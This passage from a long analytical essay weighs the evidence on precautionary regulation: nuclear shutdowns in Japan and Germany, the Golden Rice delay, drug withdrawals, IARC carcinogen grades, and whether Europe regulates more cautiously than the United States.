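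Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford enough heating. Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. They used these differences to measure how much price increases reduced electricity use and increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which together had 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be about 4,600.

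In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues compared this with 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on extrapolating beyond the cities, because the 1,280 deaths estimated there are slightly fewer than the accident's combined 1,362. Rural areas may differ in climate, residents' age and how people heat their homes.

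A bigger problem is that the shutdown could not have prevented any of those 1,362 deaths, because the accident had already happened. It was meant to prevent another one. The deaths from higher prices should be compared with the expected harm from running the remaining reactors, including the chance of a second tsunami or earthquake. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), leaves out the comparison with Fukushima and presents avoiding the winter deaths as an overlooked health benefit of nuclear power.

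It is also unclear how many of the deaths to attribute to precaution. Some closures were unavoidable while inspectors checked whether other plants could survive a similar disaster, so a realistic alternative was a shorter shutdown. The yen fell sharply from late 2012, which would have made imported fuel more expensive anyway. The government could have subsidised winter heating for the people most at risk. However, the estimate covers only the effect of higher prices and leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuel produced.

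### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In the equivalent research on Germany, the main cost is air pollution. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 in response to Fukushima and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data to predict which plants run under which conditions, then used it to estimate which would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

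This first version estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of that coming from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes a summary that puts these deaths at 1,100 a year. Together, the figures imply that the economists valued each death at roughly $7.6 million or more. Jarvis and colleagues lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version they published in a journal in 2022.

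Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a severe accident would cost €200 billion, slightly more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Closing the reactors would have to prevent one such accident every 25 to 67 years to justify a cost of €3–8 billion a year. The world had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation up to 2011. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would have one about every 750 years.

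An accident in a densely populated part of Germany might cost several times as much as Fukushima, and two accidents are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even so, the risk or the cost would have to be at least 11 times higher to close the gap. Including the cost of storing more radioactive waste probably wouldn't change the comparison much, since the reactors had already produced a great deal of waste.

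The argument is weaker on what would have happened without the 2011 decision. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. Some of the oldest would have closed within a few years under the earlier law, so the 2011 decision did not cause all the later pollution. The deaths are also estimates from the known effects of polluted air, not deaths that doctors attributed to coal plants. Much of the harm came from closing nuclear plants before coal plants, and a government worried about both hazards could have reversed the order.

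Critics of precaution also blame it for the halt in building new reactors in the United States after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. Hansen and Tickner point out that utilities had already postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and only partly because of public opposition.

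### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children, mainly in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved the crop for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. The paper's model treats approval as an investment that is hard to reverse, so a government may gain by waiting for more information even when the expected benefits exceed the costs. For waiting to be rational under this model, India must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year. That figure is the value that would explain the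 government's behaviour if the model is right, not a measurement of actual harm from the rice.

The health estimate depends on how many people would have eaten the rice. An earlier analysis by Alexander Stein and colleagues found that the rice could reduce India's burden of vitamin A deficiency by anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half. The estimate depends even more on when the rice was ready. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that farmers could have grown it from the early 2000s, but the 2000 version contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005.

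Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2017 that the main obstacle to Golden Rice was problems with plant breeding, not regulation or activists. A leading version had yielded less than comparable local rice in Philippine trials. Indian researchers reported the same year that breeding another version into a popular variety produced stunted, pale plants, because the inserted genes had disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

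Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blames regulation for most of the delay. He and other supporters reply that strict rules also slowed the breeding, by making field trials difficult and by forcing developers to choose one genetic insertion early and gather expensive safety data on it. If they chose badly, they had to start again. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how many years the rules added.

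The cause of the delay after breeders had a usable crop is clearer. Developers applied for approval in the Philippines in 2017 and received permission to grow it commercially four years later. In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the crop's safety. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had already found no safety problem with eating it. Regulation and litigation have therefore caused several years of delay, and possibly many more, but precaution does not account for the full 1.4 million life-years.

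### Does mistaken precaution encourage innovation?

Hansen and Tickner argue that even unnecessary regulation can be worthwhile if it leads to new products or knowledge, and that all four of their false positives did so. In the decision rule, such benefits would reduce C.

Their evidence is weak. They suggest that saccharin had discouraged companies from developing more expensive sweeteners, and that regulating it helped to change this. But a chemist discovered aspartame, its best-known rival, in 1965, and the FDA first approved it in 1974, three years before the saccharin label, so the label may have helped aspartame to sell but did not prompt its invention. Research on the genetic vulnerability of maize followed the real blight of 1970 and would have been just as necessary without the extra planting in 1971.

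The swine flu programme has a better claim to have done some good. It created a national system for detecting side effects that Neustadt and Fineberg considered better than anything before it, and it prompted research into Guillain-Barré syndrome. But the government could have built the monitoring system without vaccinating 40 million people, and the research seems a poor reason to credit the programme, because the programme had given hundreds of those people the syndrome.

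The evidence that regulation produces substitutes is stronger for real hazards. DuPont's search for alternatives to CFCs slowed when the prospect of further regulation receded, which suggests that companies respond to the threat of a restriction. But if the original product was harmless, replacing it brings no health benefit, and the scientists who worked on the substitute could have worked on something else. A fair estimate of the gain from innovation would subtract what those scientists would otherwise have discovered. Hansen and Tickner do not attempt this.

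## What do complete records of medicines and suspected carcinogens show?

Most of the cases so far became known because something went wrong, through either delay or needless alarm. Collections of such cases leave out the decisions that nobody remembers, such as an approval that caused no trouble or a warning that officials checked and correctly dropped. A register of every product an authority assessed includes these decisions too, which reduces selection bias and makes it possible to calculate rates, such as the share of approved drugs that were later withdrawn.

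Medicines and suspected carcinogens have some of the best registers, although each has gaps of its own.

### Withdrawn medicines

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines withdrawn from the market in at least one country because of suspected side effects, identified from official lists, textbooks and journals. For each of the 462 medicines, it compares the date of the first published report of the side effect with the date of the first withdrawal. The median lag was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

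These lags are far shorter than those for asbestos or leaded petrol. A quarter of the withdrawals took 15 years or more, so delays as long as the one over DES occur but are not typical of medicines. Doctors usually know who has taken a drug and can report what happens to them, which is rarely possible with a pollutant.

The shorter lags after 1960 are partly an artefact of the data ending in 2014. A drug launched in 1950 could have a lag of 50 years, but one launched in 2005 could have a lag of at most nine. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening of the lag among drugs launched after 1960.

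Reports of individual patients were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the 35% is based on only 26 drugs. Such reports are weak evidence by scientific standards, but they can be enough to justify a withdrawal under the rule p > C/H if patients can switch to another treatment.

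Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country each. For each of those 179, either that country overreacted or the others missed a hazard, and the list alone does not show which. The list also omits harmful drugs still on sale and false alarms that regulators rightly dismissed.

### Following every approval

A list of approvals avoids some of these problems. The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all of them until 2017. About a third later needed a significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of drug research. For most of these 71 drugs, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most serious type, or issued a safety alert. Only three drugs left the market for safety reasons.

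A later warning does not mean the approval was a mistake. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 trial patients, so regulators often cannot discover it until many more people take the drug.

Faster approval might leave more hazards undiscovered. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers all 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 under a scheme that accepts preliminary evidence of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. Of these, 36 (69%) had a safety action, typically about two years after approval.

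That figure is much higher than Downing's 32% because the cancer study counted every new warning or precaution on the label. Without those, there were six boxed warnings, four safety alerts and two withdrawals, which affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%). The cancer drugs had been on the market for less time, however. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites other research that does link faster approval to more safety problems. Some of that link may reflect the drugs themselves, since regulators tend to speed up approval of treatments for serious diseases and accept harsher side effects from them.

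### The cost of slow approval

Lists of side effects leave out patients who die waiting for a drug. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the effect of a 1992 US law, renewed in 1997, that let the FDA hire more reviewers with fees from drug companies. They valued the faster access to drugs at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

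Philipson and colleagues calculated the first figure by estimating an economic gain of $14–31 billion and converting it to years of life at $100,000 per year, not by counting patients saved. The figure therefore depends on how well spending on drugs reflects their effect on health. The fees also paid for more staff, so the study is evidence for reviewing applications faster, not for accepting weaker data.

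Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat studied how strong trial data should be. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5% chance of appearing effective in a trial. They estimated which limit would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases, using US data on the burden of disease to weigh the side effects of a useless drug against the loss of a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was roughly 24–28%. For prostate cancer, it was a little over 1%, stricter than the convention.

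A simplified example shows why the answer varies so much. Suppose 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 useful ones each go through one trial, and a useful drug has a 90% chance of passing under the 2.5% limit. The regulator would approve 25 useless drugs and reject 100 useful ones. With a limit of 25% and trials of the same size, it would approve 250 useless drugs and reject about five useful ones. Relaxing the limit therefore adds 225 useless drugs and about 95 useful ones. That is worthwhile if rejecting a useful drug does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is plausible for an untreatable fatal disease.

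The FDA generally expects two successful trials, so its actual standard is stricter than the limit for a single trial. If both trials use the 2.5% limit, a useless drug has about a one in 1,600 chance of passing both.

*Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) points out that a more lenient limit could also change which drugs companies test. If useless drugs outnumbered useful ones by four to one, the 2.4 in the example would rise to about 9.5. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models this response by assuming that a company runs a trial only if the likely profit justifies the cost. The best error limit therefore depends partly on how easily a company can profit from a drug that doesn't work.

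### How IARC grades carcinogens

IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, has been grading suspected carcinogens since the early 1970s. These "agents" include chemicals, viruses, occupations and habits. IARC convenes a working group of outside scientists to assess studies of people, studies of animals and evidence about how the agent might cause cancer.

According to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, the evidence in humans is "sufficient" if the working group can, with reasonable confidence, rule out chance, bias and confounding, which occurs when something else about the exposed people explains their illness. The evidence is "limited" if there is a credible link but one of these explanations remains possible, and "inadequate" if the studies are too few, too poor or too inconsistent, or find no link.

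Sufficient evidence in humans puts an agent in Group 1. Strong evidence of a cancer mechanism in exposed people can also put it there if the animal evidence is sufficient. Group 2A usually requires a combination of weaker evidence, such as limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. Group 2B requires only one such line of evidence.

The table compares the current totals in IARC's database with those that Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, reported.

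| Group | Meaning | Agents in 2015 | Agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 114 | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 69 | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 283 | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 504 | 498 |
| 4 | Probably not carcinogenic | 1 | No longer used |

About 47% of the agents are now in Group 3, many of them because nobody has studied them well enough, so not all of them are false alarms. IARC put only one agent in Group 4 in four decades and has since dropped the group, so its scheme has no category for suspicions that proved unfounded. The list is therefore much better evidence about real hazards than about false alarms.

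### Strength of evidence and size of risk

The grades describe how good the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Passive smoking and active smoking are both in Group 1, although active smoking is far more dangerous. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (Blair, Saracci and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of British doctors in which men who smoked one to four cigarettes a day had 5.6 times the risk of non-smokers, and those who smoked 35 to 40 had 50.7 times the risk. In the decision rule, a grade helps to estimate p, the probability that the hazard is real, but not H, the harm that a restriction would prevent.

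The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a US group that campaigns for limited regulation, complains that IARC's grades don't reflect how likely cancer is under real-world conditions. IARC openly leaves that question to others, so the complaint applies mainly to regulators and courts that treat a grade as a measure of danger.

The foundation also argues that the precautionary principle leads IARC to overstate hazards systematically. The scheme is somewhat precautionary, since an agent can enter Group 2B without adequate evidence in humans. In June 2026, for example, a working group put three widely used plastic softeners in that group on the basis of animal and mechanistic evidence (IARC, 2026).

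Pearce and colleagues, a group of more than 100 scientists, rejected the charge of bias. Many of them had served on working groups. They pointed out that fewer than one in five agents were in Groups 1 and 2A, but this proportion isn't evidence against bias unless we know how many of the agents really cause cancer.

The proportion also can't be applied to chemicals in general, because IARC does not choose agents at random. Most agents are on its list because somebody already suspected them of causing cancer. Anyone can nominate an agent, an advisory group recommends priorities, and IARC staff make the final choice. The staff favour agents that many people are exposed to and that have enough research to review.

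### How often do the grades change?

Existing counts of IARC's regradings cover only parts of its list, but they mostly show agents moving to higher groups. In 2009 experts identified 20 workplace agents as priorities for research because their classification was uncertain. *Research recommendations for selected IARC-classified agents* (Turner, Cogliano and colleagues, 2023) reports that nine of them had moved to a higher group by 2023. These agents were likely candidates for an upgrade, so the rate for all agents is probably lower.

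IARC also reviewed all its Group 1 agents in 2008–2009 and removed none. *Progress in identifying the preventable causes of human cancer* (2026) reports that 24 agents have entered the group for the first time since then. All but two, PFOA and the dioxin-like PCBs, had sufficient evidence in humans.

The table shows that Group 3 shrank by six while the whole list grew by about 90, so IARC has presumably also upgraded some agents it once called unclassifiable.

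*Listing Occupational Carcinogens* found "rather few" downgrades among workplace agents. One was glass wool, which moved from Group 2B to Group 3. Saccharin made the same move in 1999 and coffee in 2016.

This record is good evidence that Group 1 contains few false alarms. It is weaker evidence that IARC's lower grades are too cautious, because researchers have more reason to keep studying a suspected carcinogen than to clear one. No Group 1 classification has been reversed, but that depends partly on the judgement of later IARC working groups, which apply much the same criteria as earlier ones.

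### Boffetta and Blair on false positives

Most Group 1 gradings depend on epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. In 2008 Paolo Boffetta and colleagues argued in *False-positive results in cancer epidemiology* that the field is "particularly prone to the generation of false-positive results". Researchers test many combinations of exposures and diseases, emphasise subgroups in which an effect happens to appear, and may leave negative results unpublished. The paper's examples included studies that linked DDT to breast cancer and coffee to pancreatic cancer. Boffetta and colleagues worried that such findings could lead governments to adopt costly and even harmful measures.

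Blair and colleagues replied that similar flaws also hide real effects, and gave a numerical example of errors in recording exposure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers are exposed to something that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%, and researchers classify 80% of both exposed and unexposed workers correctly. They will label 160 of the exposed workers as exposed, but also 160 of the 800 unexposed workers. Half of the workers labeled exposed are then actually unexposed, and the apparent increase in risk falls from 50% to about 20%, an increase that is easy to dismiss as chance or bias.

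They also disputed the accusation that epidemiologists hype their findings. None of the examples they checked had claimed to prove a cause or called for public action, and Boffetta's co-authors had described their own early findings in similar language. Other researchers soon tested the coffee result and did not confirm it, but researchers are less likely to check a study that wrongly finds no effect.

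Blair and colleagues criticised Boffetta for relying on anecdotes, but they did not count false positives or false negatives either. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and False-Positive Results*, a letter about the dispute by Cetta, Benoni and colleagues (2010), cites a review by John Ioannidis that included 39 highly cited randomised trials that claimed an effect. Later studies replicated 19 of them, but nobody had properly retested 11 of the other 20. The review also included six non-randomised studies, and for five of these, later research contradicted the result or found a smaller effect. Six famous studies are a poor sample, but this result supports Boffetta's warning about single findings.

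Blair has the better argument about decisions. Blair and colleagues knew of no agent that IARC had classified as carcinogenic to humans from a single study, and Boffetta gave no clear example of a government acting on one false result. A regulator could share Boffetta's scepticism about new findings and still trust a review that combines many studies with animal and mechanistic evidence.

Boffetta and colleagues gave a reported link between acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres, and lung cancer as one example of a hyped false positive. IARC had lowered its grade for acrylonitrile from "probably" to "possibly" carcinogenic in the 1990s, but in 2024 it classified the chemical as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), based on sufficient evidence that it causes lung cancer.

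## Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

According to a common view, European governments restrict suspected hazards early, while the United States waits for proof. Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said in 1999 that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved a risk, whereas Europeans think it "should not be authorized if there is a chance of risk" (quoted in Wiener 2003, *Whose Precaution After All?*).

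If Lamy was right, Europe should have more regulatory false positives and the United States more missed hazards, and comparing the two would be a useful test of precaution. Most researchers have asked the simpler question of which side has stricter rules, and they disagree even on that.

### Vogel's case for a reversal

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, thinks the common view that Europe is more precautionary than the United States is true only of recent decades. In *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), a summary of his 2012 book, he argues that from 1960 to about 1990 American standards were likely to be stricter than those of the EU or individual European countries. His examples include pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and new drugs. Since then the EU has tended to be stricter, for example on genetically modified crops, antibiotics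 in animal feed, climate change, industrial chemicals and BPA in baby bottles.

There is good evidence that the United States led Europe in some of the early cases. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, report that American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45% between 1974 and 1985, while European consumption rose by 10%. In the late 1980s, British petrol could still contain about five times as much lead as American petrol. But West Germany had acted on lead before the first American health rule, so the answer can depend on the European country.

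Vogel explains the reversal by changes in public opinion, party politics and law. After 1990, alarms about new risks were more frequent and louder in Europe, while Americans had become fairly satisfied with existing rules. Both American parties had supported many of the earlier environmental laws, but Republicans in Congress strongly opposed new ones from the mid-1990s. In Europe, influential politicians on the right often continued to support stricter rules, and EU leaders raised standards as they built the single market. American courts and agencies increasingly demanded formal risk assessments, which reduce false positives. After several policy failures, Europeans turned to the precautionary principle to reduce false negatives.

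Court rulings give some support to the legal part of this explanation. The US Supreme Court required a finding of significant risk before OSHA could tighten its benzene limit. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had advised against a ban. But the court also ruled that measures could not be "founded on mere conjecture", a higher standard than Lamy's "chance of risk".

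The timing fits this explanation less well. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) point out in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that American presidents had ordered agencies to analyse the effects of new regulations at least a decade before 1990, and that the EU introduced similar analysis in 2001. If such analysis restrains precaution, it should have restrained American regulators before 1990 and European ones after 2001, the opposite of Vogel's pattern.

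Vogel also chose cases that were costly, harmful or politically prominent. In an earlier essay for IDDRI, a French policy institute, he acknowledged how hard it is to generalise about "literally thousands" of decisions over four decades.

### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid selection bias by choosing risks at random. They worked in four steps:

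1. They searched for published lists of risks, mostly in academic research on how people perceive risk, and found 11,992 entries. They removed those that concerned other regions or were too vague, merged duplicates, and had 2,878 risks left.
2. They drew 100 of these at random.
3. They looked up European and American regulation of each risk from 1970 to 2004. For each year, two researchers independently gave a score of +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They settled differences by discussion.
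4. They rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3 and used the ratings to calculate a second, weighted set of scores, also from −1 to +1.

The score reflects who acted first as well as who acted more strictly. If Europe banned a product in 1990 and the United States adopted an identical ban in 2000, Europe would score +1 for each of the ten years in between. Averaged over all 35 years, the score for that product would be 10/35, or 0.29.

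The average across all the risks and years was +0.04 with weighting and −0.02 without, and neither differed significantly from zero. The uncertainty reported for the weighted figure implies a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.11, so a large average difference is unlikely.

Hammitt and colleagues looked for a trend by comparing the first five years of the period with the last five. The average shifted towards greater European precaution by 0.06 with weighting and 0.12 without. The shift came after about 1990, as Vogel would expect, but the change between 1989 and 2004 was not statistically significant at the 5% level on either measure. On the weighted average, Europe was also slightly more precautionary throughout the period, so that measure shows no earlier American lead.

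A shift of 0.06 is small. In a sample of 100 risks, three reversals from clearly stricter American regulation to clearly stricter European regulation would produce it if the other 97 risks stayed the same. Each reversal raises a risk's score from −1 to +1, which raises the average by 2/100, or 0.02. Six reversals would produce a shift of 0.12. The weighted calculation assumes full confidence in each score. With a confidence rating of 1 out of 3, it would take nine reversals to produce a shift of 0.06.

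The small average also hides a lot of movement in both directions.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout, or no information | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards Europe | 21 |
| Moved towards the United States | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Of the 35 risks for which relative strictness changed, 21 shifted towards Europe being stricter and 14 towards the United States. Only five of the 21 went from stricter American regulation to stricter European regulation. If each of the 35 risks had been equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time.

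Vogel's claim has stronger support for environmental risks than for health or safety risks. Among the 45 risks that could harm wildlife or ecosystems, the weighted average moved towards Europe by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for health risks and 0.05 for safety risks. Many risks belong to all three groups.

### How much weight can the scores bear?

Some features of the method bias the results towards equality. The researchers scored a tie whenever they could not tell which side was stricter, and they found no information on 12 of the 100 risks. They also usually scored a tie when the two sides used different kinds of policy, such as a tax on one side and a ban on the other.

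The shift towards Europe could also have been exaggerated because older European regulations were harder for the American-based team to find than older American ones, so the United States may look too strict in the 1970s. When the two researchers suspected that a European rule existed but could not find it, one tended to score a tie and the other an American lead. Their average scores differed by 0.10, more than the whole weighted shift, although both found the same trend after 1990.

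Hammitt and colleagues also defined the two sides more broadly than Vogel did. For Europe, they looked for the most precautionary country on each risk, and for the United States they counted state laws that were stricter than federal ones. Sweden could therefore raise Europe's score in the 1970s, and California could raise the American score in the 2000s. For the period after 1990, Vogel compares the EU with the US federal government, and he says that California and other states adopted many rules similar to the EU's. The scores could therefore miss part of the change he describes.

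The sample gives every risk equal weight, however many people it harms. The list that Fabry and Garbasso reproduce includes sake, snowboarding, jogging and "CEO deaths" alongside air pollution and smoking. Some entries also overlap, so the sample contains fewer than 100 independent comparisons. Four entries concern genetic engineering and all score 0.29, and three concern amusement parks and rides and all score −0.26.

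The scores measure the law as written, so a strict rule counts the same whether or not it is enforced. A slightly stricter rule also counts the same as a far stricter one.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of precaution. Europe's highest score, 0.83, was for drinking and driving, a hazard that nobody doubted. Hammitt and colleagues did not try to date the first warning about each risk, so the scores do not measure the warning lag. If Europe acted 50 years after a credible warning and the United States acted after 60, Europe would score as more precautionary for those ten years despite having acted very late.

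### The 2013 dispute

The 100-risk study reappeared alongside about a dozen case studies in *The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two colleagues. In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published five essays about that book and Vogel's.

Several reviewers preferred Vogel's account. Adam Burgess accused *The Reality of Precaution* of "missing the wood for the trees". According to Wiener and colleagues, Burgess thought their book had better evidence, but Vogel's argument better matched his sense of the character of European precaution. Jane Winn also found Vogel's story more convincing, though she called her view "impressionistic". Bill Durodié objected in *Precautionary Tales* (2013) that neither book really explained how or why precaution had become so influential.

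Wiener and colleagues replied that the only way to find out whether Europe has become more precautionary relative to the United States is to examine a representative sample of risks. Europe had become relatively more precautionary about a few risks and the United States about a few others, but most showed no change. They are right that a general impression of European politics is weak evidence about regulation, because governments can endorse precaution in treaties and speeches without applying it to most risks.

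A better objection, from Vogel and Burgess, was that the sample would show a larger shift if it gave more weight to important risks. Wiener and colleagues called this "highly implausible", because the 5% or 6% of risks that moved towards greater European precaution would have to be many times as important as all the others. But that figure is the size of the net shift, or the share of complete reversals. In their own sample, 21 risks moved towards greater European precaution.

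The effect of weighting is easy to calculate from the unweighted scores. The 21 risks that moved towards Europe account for 26 points of change, because the five complete reversals count double. The 14 that moved the other way account for 15 points. The net change is 11 points, or 0.11 per risk. If the 21 were three times as important as every other risk in the sample, the average shift would be

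(3 × 26 − 15) / (3 × 21 + 79) = 0.44,

or four times as large. If instead the 14 were three times as important, the average would move towards the United States by 0.15. The result therefore depends heavily on weights that neither side supplied.

Wiener and colleagues did offer some evidence about which side is stricter on important risks. They judge American policy to have been stricter than European policy since 1990 on smoking and fine-particle air pollution, two of the deadliest risks in either book. But Europe has been stricter on climate change.

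Vogel also argued that his book covered only risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues rechecked their sample and found that at least 80 of the 100 risks had business among their direct or indirect causes. All five complete reversals were in this group and made up only 6% of it. This check is useful, but it again leaves out the 16 other risks that moved part of the way towards Europe.

The random sample is the better evidence on regulation as a whole, and it counts against a general reversal. But it cannot rule out a reversal in the regulation of major environmental and consumer risks, which is closer to what Vogel's cases show.

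### Beef hormones, mad cow disease and soot

The case studies in *The Reality of Precaution* show that either side can be stricter, even about similar products. The United States has approved growth hormones for cattle since 1954. The European Community banned six of them in 1985, five years before Vogel's turning point. Officials were unsure about the hormones' effects and feared that different national rules would split the common market. The United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization in 1996 and won because Europe had not provided enough scientific evidence of a health risk, but the ruling did not settle whether the hormones were harmful. Europe kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs.

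On mad cow disease (BSE), the United States was stricter than Europe in some ways. It banned British beef in 1989, seven years before the EU did, according to a table in Wiener (2014, *Risk Policy*). But it did not restrict the use of meat and bone meal in feed until 1997, nine years after Britain. The import ban cost American farmers nothing, whereas a feed rule affected them directly. A single precaution score for BSE has to combine these two decisions.

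The American rules on blood donation were more clearly precautionary. From 1999 the FDA turned away donors who had spent long periods in Britain between 1980 and 1996, and it eventually reduced the permitted total to three months. When the policy began, nobody had shown that blood could transmit variant CJD, the human form of BSE. In *Bad Blood Between the FDA and Europe*, Casagrande criticised a plan to extend the restrictions to the rest of Europe because hard evidence was lacking and blood banks were already overburdened. Wiener estimates that the policy reduced the US blood supply by 6–8% and asks whether it was a false positive.

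The warning that blood transfusions could spread variant CJD was not a false alarm under the definition used here, because doctors in Britain later identified several people who had probably caught the infection that way. These cases don't show whether the restrictions on donors prevented more deaths than the loss of donors caused. In 2022, the FDA dropped the restrictions for people who had lived in Britain.

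Diesel cars involve a trade-off between two risks, because they emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars but more soot. European governments encouraged them partly to cut carbon dioxide, and diesel's share of new cars rose from 28% in 2000 to over 52% in 2010. In the United States, where limits on soot from cars were stricter, the share was about 1%. The United States also set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles in outdoor air in 1997, while the EU's limit, which applied from 2015, was 25.

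Wiener cites estimates that particles cause 20,000–50,000 deaths a year in the United States and 150,000–370,000 in Europe. Different limits on particles cannot explain all of that gap, because Europe has more people, many of them in densely populated areas, and the estimates come from several studies with different methods. The harm from particles was also already well documented, so a stricter limit is partly ordinary prevention rather than precaution.

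### Later evidence, and what strictness cannot show

The 100-risk scores end in 2004, two years before the EU adopted REACH, its main law on industrial chemicals. The EU has since gone further than the United States in restricting neonicotinoids, BPA and the use of titanium dioxide in food. But the American limit for PFOA in drinking water, 4 nanograms per litre, is much stricter than the EU's limit of 100 nanograms per litre for the sum of 20 PFAS. These later examples, like Vogel's, are not a random sample, which weakens them as evidence.

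*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined how consistently the EU applies the principle. It compared 15 EU laws and court decisions by the severity of the suspected harm, the strength of the evidence and the action taken. Lawmakers did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidance on when to use precaution. Judges were more consistent and usually required plausible evidence of a hazard. These findings cast doubt on the claim in *How the EU Strangles Innovation*, a recent critique, that the principle "now guides all of its policymaking".

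Even a perfect measure of strictness would not show whether Europe or the United States made fewer mistakes. The United States was stricter than most of Europe on leaded petrol, which was a real hazard, and is still stricter on cyclamate, which probably does not cause cancer. Both would count equally as American precaution.

The two sides also learn from each other's mistakes, so a country can have a good record on a hazard because another country discovered the danger first. Kelsey's delays over thalidomide protected Americans partly because German doctors discovered the birth defects in the meantime. American officials likewise had warning of BSE from the British epidemic before they had found any cases at home.

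## Can the two kinds of error be fairly compared?

Wildavsky disagrees with Hansen and Tickner about how common false alarms are, but both sides could be right about their own cases, because they collected different ones. A fair comparison would count both kinds of error in a single set of warnings, chosen before anyone knew which were correct. Mazur's 31 warnings come closest, but all of them had caused public controversy, and he did not compare how governments responded.

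### Disasters get histories

People who study a disaster look for early warnings of it and often find some. Hardly anyone has a reason to look for warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, computer manufacturers sponsored research on what would happen to companies that lost their computers. Many of the resulting papers claimed that the average firm would not survive for long. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls that a bomb in London's financial district in the early 1990s wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but no firm was reported to have gone out of business. Although the papers had helped persuade companies that they needed expensive backup systems, this false alarm is not well known.

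News coverage adds to the problem. Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, warned in 1997 and 1998 about the Year 2000 bug, a fault in the way computers stored dates. His warnings got "massive coverage". By December 1999 he had reassuring evidence, but journalists found it boring. A researcher who relies on newspaper archives will therefore tend to find more warnings than corrections.

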